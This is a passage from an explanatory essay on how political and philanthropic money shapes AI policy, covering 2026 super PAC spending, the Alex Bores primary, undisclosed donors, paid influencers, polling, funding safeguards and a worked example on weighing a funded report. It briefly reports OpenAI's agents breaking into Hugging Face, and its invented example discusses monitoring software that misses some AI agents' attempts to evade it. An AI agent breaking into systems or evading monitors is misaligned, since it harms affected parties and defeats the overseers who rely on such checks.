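| Groups and individual donors favouring regulation | No combined figure | $48 million by mid-October |
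| Innovation Council Action | $100 million pledged | No election spending found |

The April count comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the July figures come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The gap of about $64 million between them may consist of pledges that donors had not yet paid and money for Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. At least one large pledge fell through when Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026).

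Leading the Future spent about $35 million, counting its spending up to July and in the general election, although this could miss some late-summer primaries. On that estimate, other AI super PACs spent about $44 million, presumably most of it for candidates who favour regulation. Curi's $48 million also includes individual donations, so it shouldn't be added to the $44 million. By either figure, supporters of regulation seem to have spent at least as much on these races as Leading the Future did.

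Super PACs are only part of the industry's political spending. Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries* page counts more than $207 million in contributions from AI industry sources to federal candidates and committees, including $42 million for Trump.

Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group, promised in March 2026 to spend $100 million on the elections. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the group set up a super PAC and dissolved it without raising or spending anything. Two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by Sacks, who made the "Doomer Industrial Complex" accusation. Craft said it was not a donor and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Hashim's publication, Transformer, depends on Coefficient's money, but anyone can check the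 directors' names in a public filing in Utah.

The spending produced few clear victories. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

High win rates don't prove much either, because a super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a senior adviser with Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

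### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future opposed his candidacy, and Public First supported it.

White reports in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that shortly before the primary, Leading the Future had spent $6.3 million and Public First about $3.5 million. By the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Public First's spending was about five times what Bores had raised by the time of White's count.

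Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished the author of a law it disliked, but the seat went to someone who wanted AI regulated. Lasher had at least $7.6 million in outside support, apparently none of it from AI super PACs, so it is hard to say how much the attacks on Bores affected the result.

The fight may have affected other politicians more than it affected the district. Leading the Future's early fundraising was a warning to anyone considering an AI bill, but it also prompted donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he feared that a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group would frighten politicians into silence. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

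### How to classify Anthropic's money

Anthropic sells AI models and supports regulating them, so some people count its political money as industry spending and others count it as support for regulation. Tech Influence Watch lists about $15.4 million from AI industry sources to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First committee that supported Bores, and describes the committee as backing "pro-artificial intelligence industry" candidates. A reader who adds up industry spending from this listing would include money spent to elect Bores, who wrote an AI safety law.

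White argues that Anthropic's political efforts often disadvantage its competitors more than they protect the public. If the law required expensive safety tests, a company that already does them would indeed lose less than its rivals, but the law would also bind Anthropic.

Employees' donations cause the same difficulty. Curi's total for safety spending includes gifts from researchers at AI companies, among them one at OpenAI, whose president was funding Leading the Future. Sorting donations by employer would put both men on the same side.

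It is better to record who paid and what they wanted in separate columns. Anthropic's gifts would then count as company money for regulation, and Andreessen's as investor money against it. Researchers could test Anthropic's motives by checking whether the candidates it backs favor any rule that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

Sledge reports that Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm millions of dollars on condition that none of it is spent on elections. The condition seems to apply to a gift made in July, after the Bores primary. White had counted $20 million from Anthropic by then. Even a strict condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers the nonprofit's other costs leaves more of its unrestricted money for elections.

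### Donors the public can't see

Build American AI, a political nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, does not have to name its donors. Neither does Public First's nonprofit arm, which supplies most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a nonprofit, and only the super PAC has to name its donors.

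Leading the Future also makes it hard to see where its money goes. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. If the corporations were passing payments on to contractors, the public would see the corporations' names but not who did the work.

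### Paid creators and advertising

The Washington Post reported in 2026 that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to warn the public about superintelligence. *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, a summary of the report in the newsletter TWiST Ticker, emphasises that the messages were about AI threatening humanity's future rather than jobs. The headline fits the newsletter's connections, since it belongs to the investor Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks.

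Groups on the industry's side also advertise. In November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy. Innovation Council Action posts videos of people sceptical of regulation. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, has published evidence suggesting that paid influencers spread some of these videos.

Viewers can discount a sponsored video, as they would any advertisement, if the creator names the sponsor at the start. A creator who hides the payment seems to be giving an independent opinion, which is more useful to the sponsor and misleads the audience. Disclosure matters more than which side paid. A reader can check a video for a sponsorship notice, then find out whether the creator discussed AI risk before the payment and whether the sponsor could approve the script.

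### Two accounts of coordination

On October 29, 2026, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published Wang's argument that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. His case rests largely on timing and personal connections. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days later. On July 28, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

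Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism, citing Hedley's posts on the movement's forum, past jobs and political donations. He also notes that Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

These connections show that people who already worried about AI organised the letter and that some of the donors described earlier supported them, but not that the organisers planned the campaign before the break-in. Groups that expect an accident will naturally respond quickly when one happens. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which more simply explains how they knew people at AI companies.

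Some of Wang's links are very weak. He mentions that the FTX Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director, but Hedley joined in 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed. Wang also writes that both members of Congress took donations from Anthropic, but US law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates. The database he cites groups donations by the donor's employer, so the money came from Anthropic's employees or a committee they fund.

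A draft of the letter written before July 21, or messages in which people planned how to use an accident before it happened, would be much better evidence. Even with such evidence, it would still be true that the agents broke into Hugging Face and that 1,300 people chose to sign the letter.

Writing in Model Republic a month earlier, Johnston reverses the accusation and blames the backlash on industry insiders and their political allies. The revelations about Innovation Council Action support part of this, since they connect executives at Sacks's firm to a group that repeats his arguments. But they don't show that everyone who distrusts the donors got the idea from the industry. Weiss-Blatt was making the accusation in 2023, long before Innovation Council Action existed.

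Both publications have ties to the dispute. Peter Thiel, an early donor to OpenAI, co-founded the Stanford Review, and Sacks once edited it, but this doesn't show that either man influenced Wang's article. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which Johnston runs and which is one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed. Readers can check Wang's dates and Johnston's filings for themselves, but have more reason to be careful about the writers' inferences.

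### Did the donors buy public worry?

If donors' spending had created Americans' worry about AI, the worry should have grown with the spending. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% in August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

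Public concern about AI jumped in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people were trying AI for the first time. Donors may have contributed, since they had been funding work on AI risk for years and some of it helped produce the extinction warnings of 2023. But when Coefficient's AI grants doubled between 2024 and 2025, public concern did not rise. Most of that money paid for research and training, which few members of the public would have noticed.

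Sacks's comparison between China and the United States looks weaker alongside the same survey's results for other countries. Ipsos, a polling company, asked people in many countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed was 36% in the Netherlands, 39% in the United States, 40% in Canada and 83% in China. An explanation that blames American donors for pessimism about AI would also have to account for the Dutch result. The American figure had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, while the donors were increasing their spending.

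The survey therefore supports Sacks's claim that Americans are much less enthusiastic than Chinese respondents, but not his explanation. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The harms people object to also weaken his argument. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Residents can see how a data centre affects their area without a campaign funded by philanthropists. Pew asked Americans who thought AI posed a high risk to society why they thought so. The most common reason, given by about a quarter, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

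Donors are more likely to have contributed to fear of extinction, since they have paid people to talk about it. Most Americans in the September 2026 Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, and Forlini reports that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. One poll can't establish that trend. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation, millions of dollars in election advertising, and more paid videos also came in 2026, and a national average can't show how much each affected opinion.

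The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million views, and the United States has about 270 million adults. If every view had come from a different American adult, and each had become newly worried, the share of American adults who are worried would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points. A 10-point rise would require 27 million newly worried adults. The effect could have been larger if the episode's ideas also spread through friends and news reports.

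A campaign group could measure its effect much better by advertising in a randomly chosen half of a set of similar cities, then hiring a pollster to question people in all of them without mentioning the campaign. The difference between the two halves would show how much worry the advertising had produced, and a second poll six months later would show how much of it lasted.

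## Safeguards, and a worked judgment

Organisations and funders can limit the influence of money in several ways. Each of them blocks some routes and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | Readers may not know how far to adjust | Little money, some privacy |
| Cap on one funder's share | One donor's power to close a group | Several donors with the same outlook | A smaller budget or slower growth |
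| Unrestricted multi-year grants | Pressure during the grant, control over projects | Who gets the grant, and the renewal | The funder may be stuck with poor work |
| Endowment | Fear of losing the next grant | Who gets the endowment, and what it invests in | A very large sum at the start |
| Outside panels | One person's taste | An outlook the panel shares | Panellists' time |
| Pooled or government funding | A single backer's leverage | Priorities the backers share | Slower decisions, political pressure |
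| Recusal | One employee's friendships or shares | The whole group's dependence | Losing well-informed people |
| Registering methods in advance | Changing the analysis to suit the result | Choice of question | Time and flexibility |
| Paying for critics | A field in which everyone agrees | The funder can ignore them | Money for work the funder may think wrong |

### What disclosure does to advice

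The best-known experiment on disclosure found that it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University guess how much money was in six jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results. The students were either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down a guess. They earned more if the guess was accurate.

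In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups were told this, in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
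| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about their incentive. They may have felt entitled to mislead people who had been warned, or they may have been trying to make up for the scepticism they expected. Estimators did become more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration offset the students' tendency to underestimate what was in the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth than they were without disclosure.

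Cain's second experiment used house prices, which people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

Later studies found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers told other people how many dots were in a grid. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could refuse the conflict, disclosure reduced the share who accepted it from 63% to 33%, and average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8.

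Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, because it reminded them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favouring disclosure make lying unrealistically easy to spot. They argue that most real bias is unintentional, and that a reminder to be honest does little for people who already believe what they are saying. This is a serious objection in AI safety, where most people on both sides seem to be sincere.

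A disclosure rule should therefore work best on ties that a group can refuse, such as an AI company's cash, which METR already turns down. A research group with only one willing funder can't easily refuse the money, so its position is closer to that of the advisers in the coin-jar experiment. However, none of these experiments tested researchers, whose reputations last much longer than the six rounds of guessing in that experiment.

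Readers don't respond consistently either. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a trial of about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group. Before their appointment, some patients received a letter about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Most of them remembered the information, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did.

People are less forgiving when they judge research by strangers. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and the American public for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025) and found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper by 28% on average. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%. Control over the paper mattered more than the size of the fee. Trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied the data could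 review the paper, and rose by 12% when the company had given up that right.

The survey measures what readers think of conflicts, not how much conflicts distort research, and some conflicts do no harm. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, by Dellavigna and Hermle, found no evidence that newspapers and magazines were kinder to films from studios with the same owner. But the respondents were right to care about control. A notice that names the funder is much more useful if it also states whether the funder could read, change or stop the report.

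### Money that is harder to withdraw

If no funder could supply more than half of a group's money, no single donor could easily shut the group down. Such a cap would have cut the Tarbell Center's funding between 2022 and 2026 from $26 million to about $5.8 million, because its other funders gave about $2.9 million and Coefficient could have given no more than that. The cap might have pushed Tarbell to find more donors, but those donors could easily have shared Coefficient's outlook.

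Matching grants are a gentler way to attract other donors. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes pledges by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors to match outside gifts, partly to make recipients more independent. But a donor who adds two dollars to each outside dollar still supplies two-thirds of the money.

Long grants, such as Epoch's three-year renewal, reduce a funder's leverage without reducing the recipient's budget. Unrestricted money also helps, because a grant for one project lets the funder choose the question.

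A group with an endowment doesn't have to renew its grants. But a group that spends $8 million a year and withdraws 5% of its endowment each year would need $160 million, and few donors will give that much to a young organisation whose work might get worse. Investing the endowment in AI companies would also create a new conflict of interest.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgments

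None of these measures affects who gets the money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to make that choice less dependent on one person. Its donors agree on a panel of four to twelve recommenders for each round, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their estimates. The donor similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct more money. Software uses these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the budget.

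The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each, and one thinks a project is the best on the list while the other two think it is worthless. Its one supporter could give it up to $100,000, though it would get nothing under a majority vote.

In 2024, twelve recommenders distributed about $19 million of Tallinn's money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six served on the main track, three on the Freedom track and three on the Fairness track. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, got $352,000 of its $505,000 from the Freedom track and nothing from the Fairness track. An AI governance laboratory at Brown University got all of its $326,000 from the Fairness track. The panels' different outlooks clearly affected who received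 money, but the main track directed 62% of the total and the Fairness track only 12%.

Tallinn still has a lot of influence, because he helps choose the recommenders, gives guidance on priorities and has the final say. Recommenders can also come from the same small field as the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six recommenders on the main track. Both help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received a grant the year before. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, which protects them from lobbying but prevents outsiders from checking their ties.

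### Public and company money in one fund

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It has grown from £15 million to £27 million, and the institute has announced its first 60 grants. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or 21% of the total.

A researcher with one of these grants has less reason to fear OpenAI than one OpenAI pays directly, because the company would have to persuade the institute to withhold the next grant. But OpenAI still has a connection to the project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the computer scientist Zico Kolter on the project's expert advisory board, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

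Pooling also can't correct a preference that all the backers share. The governments, companies and philanthropists behind the project all want research on alignment, so someone who thinks alignment is the wrong priority will have to find funding elsewhere. A better test of the project's independence would be whether it pays for research that could show that a backer's method fails, and whether the researchers can publish the result.

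A pooled fund's independence may also depend on who runs it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, created the $10 million AI Safety Fund in 2023, with the nonprofit Meridian Institute as its manager. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, lists the fund's newer grants in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

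### Recusal and registered methods

Recusal works when one person has a conflict and somebody else can do the job, but not when the whole organisation has the conflict, as Transformer does because it depends on Coefficient's funding. In a specialised field, the people with the most ties are often those who know the most, so a strict recusal rule can leave the work to someone less competent.

Researchers can register their methods by publishing the question, the test and the standard of success before they see any results. Registration seems to have reduced the sponsors' advantage in the drug trials that Oostrom studied. An AI evaluator could likewise announce before testing which results would count as dangerous and which as safe, so that it couldn't move the threshold later to please a funder.

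A funder can still choose which studies to register. A policy report also has less to register than an experiment, because much of it is judgment. Its authors could at least publish their rules for deciding which evidence to include.

### Paying people who disagree

Open Philanthropy's essay contest paid sceptics for single arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise. It asked 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it to work out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute.

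After weeks of reading and discussion, the two groups' views had hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if the two sides had disagreed merely because they lacked information or contact with opposing views, they would have moved much further.

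The sceptics did not become worried while working for an institute with a worried funder. This counts against a crude theory of influence, but the work lasted only a few weeks. The project also suggests that funders shouldn't judge such work by whether anyone changes sides, because its main benefit is to show readers the best arguments against the funder's view. Someone other than the funder should choose the critics, since a funder could easily pick weak ones.

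### Judging one report

The Northgate Institute is an invented think tank, and all the figures about it are also invented. It has published a report on software that watches AI agents and raises an alarm when they misbehave. In the institute's tests, the software missed 38 of 200 attempts to evade it, or 19%. The report concludes that such monitoring is too weak to rely on and recommends that governments license the most capable models.

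Northgate's website names its main funder, a foundation whose donors fear a catastrophe from AI. The foundation's grant database shows a gift of $5 million this year, and its tax return lists no shares in AI companies. Northgate plans to spend $8 million, so the gift covers 62.5% of its budget. The grant is due for renewal in four months. If the foundation didn't renew it, Northgate's $1 million reserve would fill the gap for only about ten weeks.

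Northgate is therefore highly dependent, but it has published the grant agreement, which gives the foundation no right to see reports in advance. Northgate's authors had been warning about weak monitoring for years before the grant. The money is more likely to have influenced who did the research and which test they chose than what they concluded. Northgate hired skilled attackers to beat the software and did not measure how it performs in ordinary use.

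A university group with government funding has run both tests. It found that the software missed 17% of skilled attacks, close to Northgate's 19%, but only 4% of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Northgate has published its code and data, and other engineers have repeated its result. The reader has no reason to discount Northgate's figure because of who paid, but it applies only to skilled attacks.

Nobody can rerun a test to check the conclusion that monitoring is too weak, so the funding matters here. Suppose the reader finds past verdicts on 40 other safeguards, of which 20 later proved too weak and 20 proved good enough. Groups with worried donors had called 18 of the 20 weak safeguards too weak, but also 9 of the 20 good ones. Government-funded groups had said the same of 16 weak safeguards and 4 good ones.

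Northgate's verdict should double the reader's odds that monitoring is too weak (18 ÷ 9 = 2), under the earlier rule for updating odds. A reader who initially thought this 50% likely would then think it 67% likely. The same verdict from a government-funded group would quadruple the odds and raise that reader's estimate to 80%.

In practice, readers will rarely find such a tidy record, so they should try several guesses. The answer would be 75% if groups like Northgate had wrongly condemned 6 of the good safeguards, and 56% if they had condemned 14. The case for licensing is weaker still, because it also depends on what licences would cost and whether they would work, and Northgate studied neither.

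### The same judgment with a company paying

Now suppose that Northgate's $5 million comes from an AI company that sells the monitoring software, and that the renewal date and reserves are the same. This time Northgate tests the software in ordinary use. The software misses 8 of 200 cases, or 4%, and Northgate concludes that the monitoring is good enough.

The 4% matches the university's result, and Northgate has again published its data, so the reader needn't discount this figure either. As before, the funder's most likely influence was on the choice of test. If company-funded groups had approved 18 of the 20 good safeguards and 9 of the 20 weak ones, the reader should again move from 50% to 67%, this time towards believing that monitoring is good enough. Someone who accepts the foundation's report in full and dismisses the company's, or the reverse, is judging them by different standards.

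Readers can justifiably discount one funder's reports more than another's when the facts differ. Suppose the company's contract lets it cut passages from the report, and groups with such contracts had approved 12 of the weak safeguards instead of 9. The reader should then move only to 60%. The same would apply to a foundation with that power and record.

The table shows how confident the reader should be in the report's verdict, depending on whether it suits the funder.

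| Who pays | Verdict suits the funder | Verdict goes against the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Worried foundation | 67% | 85% |
| Company | 67% | 85% |
| Company that can cut the text | 60% | 80% |
| Government with no preference | 80% | 80% |

The 85% comes from the same record. Company-funded groups had rejected 11 of the 20 weak safeguards and only 2 of the 20 good ones, so if they rejected a company's own product, the odds that it is too weak would be multiplied by 5.5.

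The equal figures for the foundation and the company are an assumption. Researchers have studied donors with a cause much less than companies, so the range of reasonable guesses is wider for the foundation, and its discount could be larger or smaller than the company's.

A reader who gave both reports equal weight would be back to 50% confident that monitoring is good enough, but would also know that the software misses about 4% of misbehaviour in ordinary use and 19% of skilled attacks. Whether it is good enough depends largely on how often AI agents will try to evade it, which neither report measured.
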